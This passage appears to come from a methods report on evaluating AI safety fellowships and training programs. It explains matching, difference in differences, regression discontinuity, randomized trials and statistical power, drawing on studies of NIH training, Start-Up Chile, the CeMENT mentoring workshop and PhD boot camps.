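Weighting removed about a quarter of the gap in research jobs. It had a much larger effect for the elite, cutting the odds ratio from about 3.7 to 1.77. If recorded differences explained that much, unrecorded ones could explain some of the rest. Interviewers may have noticed curiosity or ambition, but their notes have not survived. Attendees had also applied to more NIH institutes on average (3.9, compared with 2.9), so they may have been more interested in research.

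Azoulay and colleagues argue that interviewers had little evidence on which to judge applicants. Most applicants had published nothing, and the effect on publications was at least as large among them. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got in because he had studied literature and his interviewer's wife was a poet. The researchers also cite a Texas medical school that had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews. Those students did about as well as their classmates. In a sensitivity test, unrecorded differences would have had to matter more than the recorded ones to explain the results. A substantial effect is therefore credible, though the exact sizes are less certain.

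Many nonattendees trained in research elsewhere, and attendees trained for only about six months longer overall. So the study mostly compares NIH training with ordinary research training, much as a study of MATS might compare it with other fellowships.

Attendees who stayed for three years published 106% more than nonattendees, and those who stayed for two published 49% more. Azoulay and colleagues urge caution about their own figures because the people who stay are often those whose research is already going well. For the same reason, a similar pattern among fellows who take an extension would not prove that longer training works.

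### Comparing changes over time

If two groups differ at the start, an evaluator can compare how much each one changes, a method called difference in differences. *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees* (Fodor and Tidmarsh, 2024) used it to study a 2023 Australian conference for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The study surveyed attendees before the conference and six months later, and put the same questions to people from the movement's mailing list and Facebook groups who had not attended. Seventy-eight people answered both times. The questions covered recent behavior and current views, not whether the conference had helped.

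Attendees had been to more of the movement's events in the previous six months (5.7, compared with 3.1) and had more friends in it (12.9, compared with 4.9), but had donated less. Over the next six months, attendees' average donations rose by 43 Australian dollars and the other group's fell by 1,263:

43 − (−1,263) = 1,306

This was the only statistically significant result among 20 numerical measures, and Fodor and Tidmarsh doubt that it is real. The Australian tax year ends in June, so people who give once a year would have reported a large gift in the first survey and none in the second. Without the suspected annual donors, the difference was $341 and no longer significant.

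The other measures barely changed in either group. With 78 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. One attendee also pointed out in a comment that the most committed people had little room to become more involved.

Difference in differences assumes that, without the program, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. The annual donors violated that assumption, and AI safety fellowships could violate it more seriously by choosing people whose careers are already taking off. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* describes a similar problem in medical research. Its combined data from five countries showed a small benefit from grants, but it attributes that benefit to young scientists who already published often and were still developing. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the two groups' progress over several years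 before they applied.

### How regression discontinuity works

Matching and difference in differences both require the evaluator to account for whatever made participants different. Regression discontinuity relies instead on how the program chose participants, and estimates an effect by comparing people just above and just below a cutoff score.

Take a program that admits everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. The evaluator records each applicant's score and finds out later whether they have a safety job. Applicants with higher scores will usually do better, whether or not they got in. The evaluator fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to those admitted, then extends both lines to a score of 70. If the first line reaches 50% and the second reaches 75%, the estimated effect is 25 percentage points. Both lines come from a single equation:

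Outcome = a + τ × admitted + b × (score − 70) + d × admitted × (score − 70) + error

"Admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for everyone else. The estimated effect, τ, is the jump at the cutoff. The rejected applicants' line has height a at the cutoff and slope b, and d allows the admitted applicants' line to have a different slope.

The main assumption is that people just above and just below 70 would have had nearly the same prospects if nobody had got in. The cutoff doesn't have to be arbitrary. ML4Good, for instance, may admit everyone who meets a fixed standard, even if it has room for more. But the assumption fails if staff raise a favorite applicant's score from 69 to 70, or if the same cutoff also decides who gets a grant. The lines fitted on each side of the cutoff must also have the right shape, because fitting straight lines to a smooth curve can show a jump that isn't there.

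Evaluators can check for most of these problems. An unusually large number of applicants just above the cutoff suggests that someone adjusted scores. Applicants' past publications, age and experience should not jump at the cutoff, since the program can't have affected them. The estimate should stay similar when the evaluator uses a wider or narrower range of scores, and outcomes should not jump at scores other than the cutoff.

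### A cutoff that some people cross

Programs don't always select applicants strictly by score. In *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017) studied Start-Up Chile, a government program that gave new companies about $40,000 and shared office space for six months. The program ranked applicants and normally had 100 places per round. But it favored very young companies, and some of the companies it chose declined, so ranking above the cutoff raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points.

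Participants could also compete for a place in an "entrepreneurship school", which offered monthly meetings with staff, peers and industry experts, plus introductions and publicity. They pitched to judges, and about a fifth of those who competed got a place. Staff used an informal cutoff, rejecting most companies that scored below 3.6. Scoring above the cutoff raised the chance of a place by about 52 percentage points.

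An evaluator can allow for this by dividing the jump in the outcome by the jump in participation. If scoring above 3.6 raised the share of companies with investors by 10 points, the effect of the school would be 10 divided by 0.52 (the jump in participation), or about 19 points. The result applies only to companies for which the cutoff determined whether they took part.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee estimated that adding the school to the money and office space doubled the average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8 and roughly tripled the capital raised. The number of companies did not jump at either cutoff. Companies scoring above 3.6 were more likely to have raised money beforehand, mostly from family and friends, but adjusting for this did not change the results.

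The study found no evidence that money and office space helped on their own. This finding is weaker than the sample size suggests, because dividing by a small jump in participation magnifies the chance error. With a jump of 16 percentage points at the cutoff, a study needs about 37 times as many people to be as precise as it would be if everyone followed the cutoff. The 3,258 applicants therefore provided roughly as much information as 88 would have with everyone following it. The result for the school is more relevant to fellowships, since mentoring and introductions are a large part of what fellowships offer, but it came from only 276 companies, 59 of which attended.

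### What winning a grant does to a research career

Regression discontinuity is common in studies of research funding, where committees score many applicants and fund those above a cutoff. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) examined every application for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship from 1980 to 2000. A fellowship led to about one additional publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. Comparing applicants near the cutoff produced a similar estimate to an ordinary regression on all of them. Jacob and Lefgren's study of standard NIH research grants, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, estimated an increase of only 7% and suggested that researchers who are turned down often find money elsewhere.

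Fellowships can also affect who stays in research. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* estimates that a fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points among people who applied to NIH between 1996 and 2008.

A Dutch grant for recent PhDs had a larger effect on careers but no visible effect on research. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers. The funder awarded grants strictly by rank.

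| Outcome | Narrowly missed the grant | Narrowly won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next, mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Winners who barely made the cutoff did not have more publications or citations than applicants who barely missed it, which suggests that the grant did not increase either. An AI safety fellowship could likewise help more people get good jobs without changing their research.

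The figures also show how rejection can affect the comparison group. Among those who applied for the next grant, about a quarter of the narrow losers won it, compared with 44% of the narrow winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, the share of losers who won would have been about 15% instead of 10%, so discouragement or a lack of resources may account for about a third of the gap. Similarly, a fellowship would look more effective if near-miss applicants gave up on AI safety after being rejected, even though they might have stayed in the field if the fellowship had never existed.

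The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 14 funding programs in Europe and North America. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20% of those who won early funding won later funding, compared with 18% of those who did not, a gap that could be due to chance. Among all applicants, the figures were 26% and 15%, so most of that gap reflected differences between the two groups that existed before the funding decision.

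Traag and colleagues also found that comparing only people who reapply can mislead evaluators. *Early-career setback and future career impact* proposed that failure might strengthen researchers or screen out the less determined ones. Rejected applicants who reapplied did have more citations than earlier winners who reapplied. But there was no such gap among all applicants near the cutoff, whether or not they reapplied, which suggests that rejected applicants mostly tried again if their work was going well. An AI safety evaluator should likewise follow every near-miss applicant, including those who left the field.

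### Why a cutoff needs a larger sample

In a randomized trial, both groups contain people with high and low scores, so it is easy to separate the effect of the program from the effect of being a stronger applicant. With a cutoff, everyone admitted has a higher score than everyone rejected. The data have to reveal both the slope of the lines and the jump between them, which leaves more room for error. The required sample grows by a factor of:

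1/(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between an applicant's score and whether they got in. In a trial it is zero, so the factor is 1. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is at the median, r² is 2/π, or 0.637, and the factor is 1/(1 − 0.637) = 2.75. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD then takes about 2,160 people instead of 784. Detecting a rise in employment from 50% to 60% takes about 1,060 people on each side of the cutoff instead of 385.

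That calculation assumes that straight lines fit the whole range of scores. An evaluator could rely less on this assumption by using only people close to the cutoff, but their scores are spread more evenly, which raises r² to 0.75 and the factor to 4. Detecting the same rise in employment would then take about 1,540 people on each side of the cutoff, more than 50 ARENA cohorts of 30.

### The proposed near-miss study

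In the 2026 audit of 17 programs, Laura Thomas-Walters proposed a regression discontinuity study using the programs' past application scores. The evaluator would check whether applicants near the cutoff were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary outcome. The study would require no change to admissions, and it would need no survey because both outcomes are often visible on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings.

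Most programs are too small to do this alone, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling them. A 7 at one program may mean something different from a 7 at another, so the evaluator should measure each score as a distance from that program's cutoff in that round. The evaluator should then compare each fellow only with people who applied to the same round.

If even the pooled sample is too small, the evaluator can instead compare admitted applicants directly with those who narrowly missed admission, without fitting lines. This requires a smaller sample but leaves some selection bias. If each additional point on the application score goes with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a safety job, and the admitted group scored 6 points higher on average, then 6 percentage points of the difference would exist even without the program. The evaluator could reduce the bias by also matching applicants on earlier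 publications and experience.

A study of past records is easy to manipulate because the outcomes already exist. One commenter on the audit pointed out that a program could run the analysis privately and share its data only if it liked the results. The evaluator should preregister the study by publishing the outcome definitions, the range of scores and the analysis plan before anyone looks up career outcomes. Programs should also agree in advance to take part and to let the evaluator publish the results, whatever they are.

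The coders who classify careers should not know who got into the program. An assistant or an AI tool could first remove every mention of a fellowship from each job history. Two coders would then apply a written definition of safety work to the remaining entries, and the evaluator would report how often the coders agreed.

Evaluators need to search equally thoroughly for people in both groups. Programs tend to know where their alumni are, but people they rejected may be harder to find. For example, 60% of each group might have safety jobs, but the evaluator might find 95% of the fellows and only 75% of the near misses. If the evaluator counts everyone else as having left the field, the results will be 57% and 45%, and the program will appear to have an effect of 12 percentage points when it has none. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee searched the web for every company that had applied, whether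 or not it had taken part. They also surveyed the applicants, but only 9% answered.

Applicants gave their information for an admission decision, not for research on their careers. Thomas-Walters recommends asking past applicants for fresh consent or documenting a legitimate interest in using the data, which is a legal basis under European privacy law. The analysis should also replace names with codes and report no individual results. Future application forms could include a checkbox for research use. Asking at that stage also helps the study, because people who have just been rejected may be less willing to agree than those who were accepted.

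### Time to first job

A check at 18 months could come too early for MATS fellows who take a 12-month extension, while a check at 36 months could miss the benefit of entering the field sooner.

Recording the month in which each person starts their first full-time safety job avoids having to choose one date. Suppose that the records show these shares with a job:

| Months since the decision | Fellows | Near-miss applicants | Gap |
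|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 12 | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| 18 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 24 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 30 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

If each gap lasts for six months, the average fellow gains:

6 × (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 2.7 months

For 120 fellows, that is 27 additional years of work, even though the program has not increased the number of people who eventually enter the field. The calculation counts time from the first job onward, so the evaluator should check separately whether people keep their jobs.

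Evaluators should include people who never find a safety job, because averaging the time to a job only among those who found one can make a good program look slow. If a fellowship helps ten people enter the field at month 30 who would otherwise never have entered, their late entry raises that average. Counting everyone's time in the field gives the program credit for those ten people.

Follow-up for both groups should start on the date of the admission decision, since near-miss applicants have no graduation date. People who apply more than once should stay in the group they were assigned to after their first application. Otherwise, someone who narrowly missed out in January and got in the following January would count as a success for the program, and the analysis would omit the year they spent waiting.

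### Whether MATS has a usable cutoff

In its summer 2026 round, MATS had a language model score applicants' materials and sent the highest scorers on to the final stage, according to an analysis of its selection process (MATS, 2026). But applicants who only just reached that stage almost never got a place. Passing the cutoff barely changed an applicant's chance of becoming a fellow, so comparing applicants just above and just below it would reveal almost nothing about the fellowship's effects.

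The important decisions came later, when mentors ranked their applicants. An evaluator could combine the mentors' lists by measuring how far each applicant ranked from the point where that mentor's offers stopped, much as Bol and colleagues measured each applicant's distance from the funding line. But MATS had 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so a typical mentor took only one or two people. The lowest-ranked person to get an offer may have been the mentor's clear favorite, far ahead of the next person on the list.

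The 63 waitlisted applicants are probably a better comparison group. Mentors thought well enough of them to rank them, and they ranked only a minority of the people who reached the final stage. The evaluator could compare them with the 126 people who received offers, matching on research area, application score and earlier publications. Some selection bias would remain because mentors preferred the people who got offers, although application materials only weakly predict how mentors later rate their fellows.

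A single cohort, with 63 waitlisted people and 126 with offers, could reliably detect only an effect on employment of about 21 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point effect would take roughly 290 waitlisted people and 580 with offers, or about five cohorts of this size. MATS runs more than one cohort a year, so it could collect that many within a few years, or sooner if other fellowships contributed their waitlists.

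Some waitlisted people may receive a place after others decline. The evaluator should keep them in the waitlisted group and adjust for the smaller difference in participation between the groups, as in the Start-Up Chile study. Moving them into the fellows' group would remove the strongest people from the waitlisted group. Other waitlisted people will join another fellowship or a later MATS cohort, so the study would mainly measure the benefit of getting into MATS now rather than taking one of those alternatives.

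### The dispute over the best fellows

Near-miss studies don't compare the strongest participants, who may matter most, with anyone similar. Someone who had rated hundreds of applicants for programs such as ML4Good's wrote in response to the audit that they expected the best three of 15 participants to often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best participants are also the most likely to find a safety job without help.

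Who is right depends on what the program changes. For example, the three best participants might each produce 20 units of valuable research a year, and the other 12 might each produce 1.

| What the program does | Calculation | Research gained |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the best three into the field three months sooner | 3 × 20 × 0.25 | 15 units |
| Raises the other 12 people's chance of a ten-year career by 25 points | 12 × 0.25 × 10 × 1 | 30 units |
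| Makes the best three 10% more productive for ten years | 3 × 20 × 10 × 0.1 | 60 units |

Thomas-Walters's reply is persuasive if the program mainly affects whether and when people enter the field. But if it makes the best people even slightly better at research, that benefit could outweigh everything else, and a near-miss study would not detect it.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. In the NIH physician study, attendance increased the number of highly cited papers at least as much as the number of ordinary ones, and all seven Nobel Prize winners in the sample had attended. But selection is hardest to rule out for exceptional careers, as the large drop in the odds ratio after weighting suggests. The Dutch grants had no visible effect on research output, although that result covers only people near the cutoff.

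Evaluators could learn more about the best fellows by following people who received an offer but could not accept it because of a visa problem, an illness or a family commitment. They would need to exclude people who declined for a better job, because their careers were already advancing faster. Each cohort would have only a few such cases, so programs should start recording why people decline.

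## Randomized trials of training and mentoring

A lottery is a simple way to get a comparison group that resembles the participants, because chance alone decides who gets a place. Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial of an AI safety course or fellowship. But researchers have randomized places in comparable programs for economists, medical researchers, high school students and animal advocates.

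### What random assignment removes and what it leaves

In the earlier example, the gap between participants and rejected applicants combined the program's effect (A₁ − A₀) with selection bias (A₀ − R₀). If a lottery fills the places, winners and losers would on average have done equally well without the program, so the selection bias averages zero. The lottery also balances, on average, differences that nobody recorded, such as ambition, which matching can't remove.

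In a small trial, the winners may still be stronger than the losers by chance. Evaluators can reduce this risk by grouping similar applicants and drawing lots within each group. If the odds of winning vary between groups, evaluators need to compare winners only with losers from the same group. Suppose that eight applicants in a strong group compete for six places, and eight in a weaker group compete for two. If 80% of the strong group and 40% of the weaker group would find safety jobs with or without the program, about 70% of all winners and 50% of all losers will find them. Comparing all winners with all losers would then suggest that the program raised employment in safety jobs by 20 percentage points, although it had no effect.

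Even with a lottery, a study can lose people before it ends, which is called attrition. For example, 100 people might win places and 100 might lose. A year later, 80 winners answer a survey and 48 of them (60%) have safety jobs, while 60 losers answer and 30 of them (50%) do. The apparent effect is 10 points, but about 20 of the winners who answered would not have done so if they had lost. The rate among the other 60 winners could be anywhere from 47%, if all 20 have safety jobs, to 80%, if none do. The effect on people who would have answered whether they won or lost could therefore be anything from −3 to 30 points. This calculation follows a method that Lee proposed in 2009 and assumes that winning never makes anyone less likely to answer. Here too, using public career records avoids most of the uncertainty.

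Applicants who lose the lottery may also get in later or join a rival fellowship. As in a near-miss study, the evaluator should keep everyone in their original group and adjust for the difference in attendance between the groups. Even with a lottery, the alternative to one fellowship is often another fellowship.

Finally, the two groups can affect each other. The comparison will understate the effect if winners share materials and contacts with losers, and overstate it if winners take jobs that losers would otherwise have had. For example, if there are 100 people in each group and ten jobs go to winners instead of losers, the employment gap between the groups grows by 20 percentage points without adding anyone to the field.

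### The CeMENT workshop for women economists

The published trial most similar to a trial of a research fellowship tested CeMENT, a mentoring workshop for women in junior faculty posts at research universities. A committee of the American Economic Association ran the two-day workshop every two years from 2004 to 2014. Groups of four or five women met with one or two senior economists in their area and spent about an hour on each participant's paper or grant proposal. Panels of mentors also discussed publishing, grants and how to get tenure (a permanent academic post).

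More women applied than the workshop could take. The organizers removed incomplete and unsuitable applications, grouped the rest by research area and drew lots within each group. For example, a group of eight applicants might have five places. The organizers told everyone in the draw that places were assigned at random.

*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reported interim results for the first three workshops, which had 217 applicants. By chance, every 2006 applicant from a top-ten economics department won a place. Across the three workshops, 11% of winners and 2% of losers had already published in a top journal. Three years after the first two workshops, winners were 20 percentage points more likely than losers to have such a publication, but adjusting for their earlier records reduced the difference to 9 points.

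The interim results also show how slowly effects on research can appear. With the same adjustment, winners had about 0.5 more publications than losers after one year, which could easily be chance. They had 1.6 more after three years and 2.7 more after five, although the five-year figure covers only the 79 women from the first workshop.

Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, followed 202 winners and 163 losers from all six workshops until 2018. They could not trace seven women, whom they counted as having left the tenure track. Twenty-eight losers attended a later workshop, so the estimates below adjust for the difference in attendance. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

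| Outcome | Average for all 365 women | Estimated effect of attending | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a tenured or tenure-track job | 74% | +11 points | 0 to 22 |
| Has such a job at a top-100 institution | 28% | +16 points | 5 to 27 |
| Has tenure anywhere | 55% | −5 points | −17 to 6 |
| Has tenure at a top-50 institution | 13% | +9 points | 1 to 17 |
| Has tenure at an institution outside the top 200 | 19% | −12 points | −22 to −2 |
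| Works outside academia | 23% | −10 points | −20 to 1 |
| Publications before tenure | 7.3 | +1.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Major federal grants before tenure | 0.27 | +0.15 | −0.03 to 0.33 |

The researchers corrected these figures in 2020 after finding that they had matched the publication and grant records to an out-of-date list of who had won places. They had also counted three women who applied twice as both winners and losers. The corrections made little difference. In an earlier draft by Ginther and colleagues, the effect on having a tenured or tenure-track job was 10.7 points instead of 11.0, and the effect on publications was 1.51 instead of 1.59.

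The workshop seems to have kept women in academia and moved them toward higher-ranked institutions, but it did not increase the share with tenure. The first and third rows imply that participants were about 16 points more likely to be on the tenure track but not yet tenured, so some of the eventual effect was still unknown in 2018.

The true effects may also be smaller than the estimates in the table. A trial of this size could reliably detect only an effect of about 16 points or more on having a tenured or tenure-track job, and statistically significant estimates from such trials tend to be too high. The researchers registered the trial after it had started, and they tested for tenure at several ranks of institution, which made a significant result by chance more likely. At top-100 institutions, for instance, the estimated effect on tenure was 6 points and not significant. The rise in publications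 is more convincing because the interim results had already pointed to it.

### Whether the workshop worked through networks

*Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* (Ginther and Na, 2021) investigated how two days could have such lasting effects, using data on 512 women who had applied to the workshops held from 2004 to 2016. Attending gave women about three more coauthors before tenure, an increase of 51%. But only 20 of the 3,161 publications in the data came from partnerships formed at the workshop, so participants must have found most of their new coauthors elsewhere. Ginther and Na think the advice given at the workshops helped participants do so.

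When Ginther and Na adjusted for the number of coauthors, the effect on publications fell from 1.6 to 0.57, while the effect on publications in top journals stayed the same. This adjusted result is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because the lottery assigned places and not coauthors. Women who write more papers usually gain more coauthors, so publishing more may partly explain the larger networks. The organizers also gave some earlier applicants another chance to attend after 2014, which made the later groups less comparable. The effect on coauthors was slightly larger (3.5) among the women in the main evaluation.

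### Trials of mentor training, coaching and summer programs

A program can also randomize which mentors receive training. Pfund, House and colleagues (2014), in *Training Mentors of Clinical and Translational Research Scholars*, tested an eight-hour course for research mentors at 16 academic health centers. The main outcome was the change in mentors' ratings of their own skills, which, like all self-ratings, is weak evidence. The trained mentors' mentees also reported larger improvements in their mentors' skills and more changes in their mentors' behavior than the control group's mentees did. Chance alone would produce differences that large at most about three times in a thousand. The mentees' reports are more useful than the mentors' own ratings, but they don't show that anyone did better research.

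Okuyemi, Weber-Main and colleagues (2026), in *Grant writing coaching groups*, randomized parts of a program instead of admission to it. Their trial had 367 early-career medical researchers in 76 groups, and every group received five months of coaching. Half the groups also had access to up to 10 hours of one-to-one coaching over the next 18 months. Separately, half had each participant's scientific mentor review a draft, attend a session and meet the coach. These were the shares of faculty members who won a national grant within 30 months:

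| | Mentor not formally involved | Mentor formally involved |
|---|---|---|
| Five months of coaching | 25% | 34% |
| Five months plus one-to-one coaching | 30% | 52% |

With the rows combined, 42% of faculty won a grant if their mentor was involved and 28% if not. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, this difference was statistically significant, but the benefit of extra coaching was not. Mentor involvement made little difference to postdoctoral researchers (23% compared with 21%), although the trial was too small to establish that it helps them less than it helps faculty.

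The trial can't show whether coaching works, because everyone received it. Okuyemi and colleagues point out that 43% of the faculty who applied for standard National Institutes of Health research grants or their equivalents succeeded, compared with 17.6% nationally. But the program accepted only people who already had the preliminary data and resources to compete, so they would probably have done better than average without coaching. The program turned away 158 eligible applicants because it was full. If it had chosen participants at random from all eligible applicants, the 158 left out could have served as a control group without coaching.

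Randomly assigning whole groups also left the four versions of the program with different mixes of professions. One had no epidemiologists or data scientists, while the others had between 9 and 16.

*STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports a trial that is a closer parallel to training people to enter a new field. The trial randomized places in science and engineering programs for high school students, which lasted one week, six weeks or six months. Students offered a place were more likely to graduate from an elite college and to earn a degree in science or engineering. They seem to have benefited largely by learning how college admission works and applying to more selective colleges. An AI safety fellowship could likewise raise its placement rate by changing which jobs people apply for.

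### Career calls and an online course for animal advocates

Animal Advocacy Careers, an organization that helps people find work that benefits animals, ran two randomized trials of services much like those offered in AI safety. One tested a career advice call of about an hour, and the other a nine-week online course. It registered its plans in advance and published the data.

| | Career call | Online course |
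|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited at random | 68 | 161 |
| Took up the offer | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least 10% of the course |
| Finished | 62 | 42 |

People in both trials answered a survey about their attitudes, plans and actions six months after applying. Those invited to a call were about 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to report a new role that they thought could help animals. The course mainly affected long-term career plans, by as much as if about one in ten people had changed theirs substantially. Neither service appeared to change attitudes.

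These results are less reliable than the random assignment suggests, because people in the control groups were less likely to complete both surveys. When Rethink Priorities, a research organization, reanalyzed the data, it found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. The organization had also checked participants' LinkedIn profiles 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which avoided the problem of missing surveys. It considered the results promising, but classifying jobs was subjective, and many people had not had time to act on their plans.

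Animal Advocacy Careers guessed that the course was slightly more cost-effective than the calls, mainly because each call place took about 3.5 times as much staff time as a course place. The trials can't confirm this, because different people applied to each service, and those who wanted calls tended to know more about effective altruism already. Randomly assigning a single pool of applicants to either the course or a call would have allowed a fair comparison.

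### Designs that AI safety programs could use

The simplest option is a lottery near the admission cutoff. A program would admit its clear favorites, reject unsuitable applicants and choose randomly among the rest. A lottery needs fewer people than the near-miss design but, like that design, estimates the program's effect only on applicants near the cutoff.

ARENA and BlueDot could run a randomized trial more easily than MATS, since they don't need a volunteer mentor to agree to each participant. BlueDot is also large enough to get a precise result quickly if it has more suitable applicants than places. It could test whether its course leads people to apply for fellowships, and whether they get in.

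A waitlist trial gives everyone a place but randomizes when they start. ARENA could admit 60 people, draw lots for places in its next two rounds and test both groups just before the second round begins. This would be a good way to measure effects on skills but a poor way to measure effects on careers, because the comparison ends once the second group has taken the course. The CeMENT trial would have found almost nothing if its control group had attended a year later. People in the second group could also put off looking for a job because they have a guaranteed place, which would make the course look more effective than it is.

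Two programs could instead share their applicants and randomly assign the people both would accept to one program or the other, so nobody would miss out on training because of the trial. The trial would show which program is better for those people, but not whether either is better than no training. It would also need many participants, because two good programs may differ only slightly. If 60% of one program's alumni and 65% of the other's would find safety jobs, detecting the difference would take nearly 1,500 people in each program.

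Randomizing parts of the program within a cohort would disrupt admissions least. MATS could choose its 120 fellows as usual, then randomly give half of them practice job interviews. In a separate draw, it could give half of the 120 a second weekly meeting with an experienced researcher. All 120 fellows would contribute to both comparisons, as in the grant coaching trial. MATS could also offer training to a random half of its mentors after they had chosen their fellows. Fellows who share an office will pass on what they learn, so it may be better to randomize by team, even though this makes the estimates less precise.

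The organizers can use a component trial to decide which parts of the fellowship to keep, and they could repeat it with every cohort. The results can't settle whether a funder should pay for the fellowship.

### The case for and against randomizing admission

When commenters on the 2026 audit suggested that MATS randomize one admission round, MATS co-leader Ryan Kidd raised several objections. His first was that the world may have only a few years before AI matches human abilities, so every cohort matters, and choosing even slightly weaker fellows could waste the best mentors' time.

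How much research a program loses by using a lottery depends on how many places the lottery covers and how well the program could have ranked the applicants in it. Suppose that MATS draws lots for 20 of its 120 places among 40 borderline applicants, and that the better 20 would each produce 1.1 units of research and the others 1 unit each. Those places would yield 22 units with a perfect ranking and 21 on average with a lottery, a loss of less than 1% for the whole cohort.

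Real rankings are far from perfect. In the audit, Laura Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had initial ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is one person's judgment of a small group, but it suggests that MATS would lose little by choosing by lottery among applicants with similar ratings.

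Kidd's second objection is harder to answer. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and the best ones want to work only with the strongest applicants. MATS can't make them accept someone they don't want, and could lose them by trying. But it could ask each mentor to name two applicants they would be equally happy to take, then pick one at random. Mentors with a clear favorite would not take part. If 30 mentors agreed in each cohort, two cohorts would provide about enough people to detect an effect of 0.5 SD on a test of skill. Detecting a 10-point effect on employment would take about 13 cohorts, so MATS would need to pool its data with other fellowships.

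The third objection is that results would arrive too late. Kidd says the most valuable outcomes, such as new organizations and leading roles, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear after the program. CeMENT's effects on publications took even longer. If advanced AI is only two years away, a trial that starts now could affect very few admission decisions. But on a longer timeline, delaying a trial would mean making more decisions without its results. MATS began in the winter of 2021–22, so a lottery in one of its first few cohorts could already have informed several years of spending.

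Evaluators can measure some outcomes sooner. Kidd suggested asking experts to judge fellows' research at the end of the program. In a lottery trial, the evaluator could pay winners and losers to complete the same short research task, and have experts score the work within weeks without knowing who won the lottery. This would measure skill, but not whether people enter the field or start organizations.

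Kidd also doubted that a trial would change many decisions. It might help funders compare fellowships with academic grants or other uses of money, but many of those alternatives are already well funded. A commenter replied that a trial could also help MATS improve the program, for example by showing that fellows get more jobs but not better ones, or that some go on to make AI systems more powerful rather than safer. This is a good reason to run a trial only if MATS would act on the findings. Thomas-Walters argued that urgency is a reason to prefer the near-miss study, which doesn't affect any cohort. That study is the more practical place for MATS to start.

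Other commenters worried about fairness, since the best applicant could lose a place by chance at an important point in their career. Limiting the lottery to borderline applicants would avoid this risk for the clear favorites. For the borderline applicants, a lottery may be fairer than a ranking based on small and unreliable differences, if the program explains the rules before anyone applies. CeMENT used a lottery for a decade and told applicants about it.

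One commenter suggested giving applicants who lost the draw a certificate showing that they had qualified for it. This would reduce the harm to their careers, but it would also change what the trial measures. If employers valued the certificate as much as a place in the program, any remaining difference in jobs would come from the training and contacts rather than the credential.

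## How to read a null result from a small study

Most AI safety programs train so few people that a study of a single program, even a randomized trial, will probably find no statistically significant effect. A null result can mean that the program achieves little, or that the study was too small to detect its effect. A study of short courses for PhD students shows how hard it can be to tell which.

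### The boot camp study

Many American universities offer new PhD students a boot camp of two days to two weeks, or a summer "bridge" program of four to eight weeks. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) followed 294 life science students at 53 institutions through the first two years of their PhDs. Forty-eight had attended a boot camp or bridge program in the summer before or after their first year, and 246 had not.

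The researchers measured skill much more carefully than alumni surveys do. Students submitted a piece they had written alone, once before the PhD and again at the end of each year. Two experts with biology PhDs, who didn't know whose work they were reading, independently scored each piece on skills such as experimental design and drawing conclusions from data. Their scores agreed closely. The researchers also verified students' publications and surveyed them about their confidence, their advisers and their sense of belonging.

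Feldon and colleagues made 115 comparisons between the two groups and repeated them with more adjustments for students' backgrounds. Two differences were significant in the first set and four in the second, all in favor of students who had not attended. Chance alone would produce about six significant differences in 115 tests, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers had predicted this null result because people usually learn more when teaching is spread over a longer period. They concluded that short courses "may not durably impact student outcomes" and that the money might be better spent on methods with stronger evidence.

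### What the study could have detected

When two groups differ in size, the standard error of the difference between them, in SDs, is:

√(1/48 + 1/246) = 0.158, or about 0.16

The minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the standard error, or about 0.44 SD, which is more than four times the median effect in Kraft's collection of education trials. If boot camps had raised a skill by 0.2 SD, which Kraft would call a large effect, the study would have had only about a 24% chance of detecting it. The study's power was low partly because its groups were uneven in size, so they provided only as much information as 161 students divided equally.

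These figures are approximate. If students' earlier writing explained 40% of the variance in their later scores, adjusting for it would reduce the minimum detectable effect to about 0.34 SD. Similarities among students at the same institution could raise it again. Feldon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was not optimal, but they calculated effect sizes only for comparisons with p-values of 0.1 or less. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the true effect is zero.) The p-values for the four skills that boot camps taught most often were all at least 0.2, so they gave no effect sizes for the comparisons that matter most.

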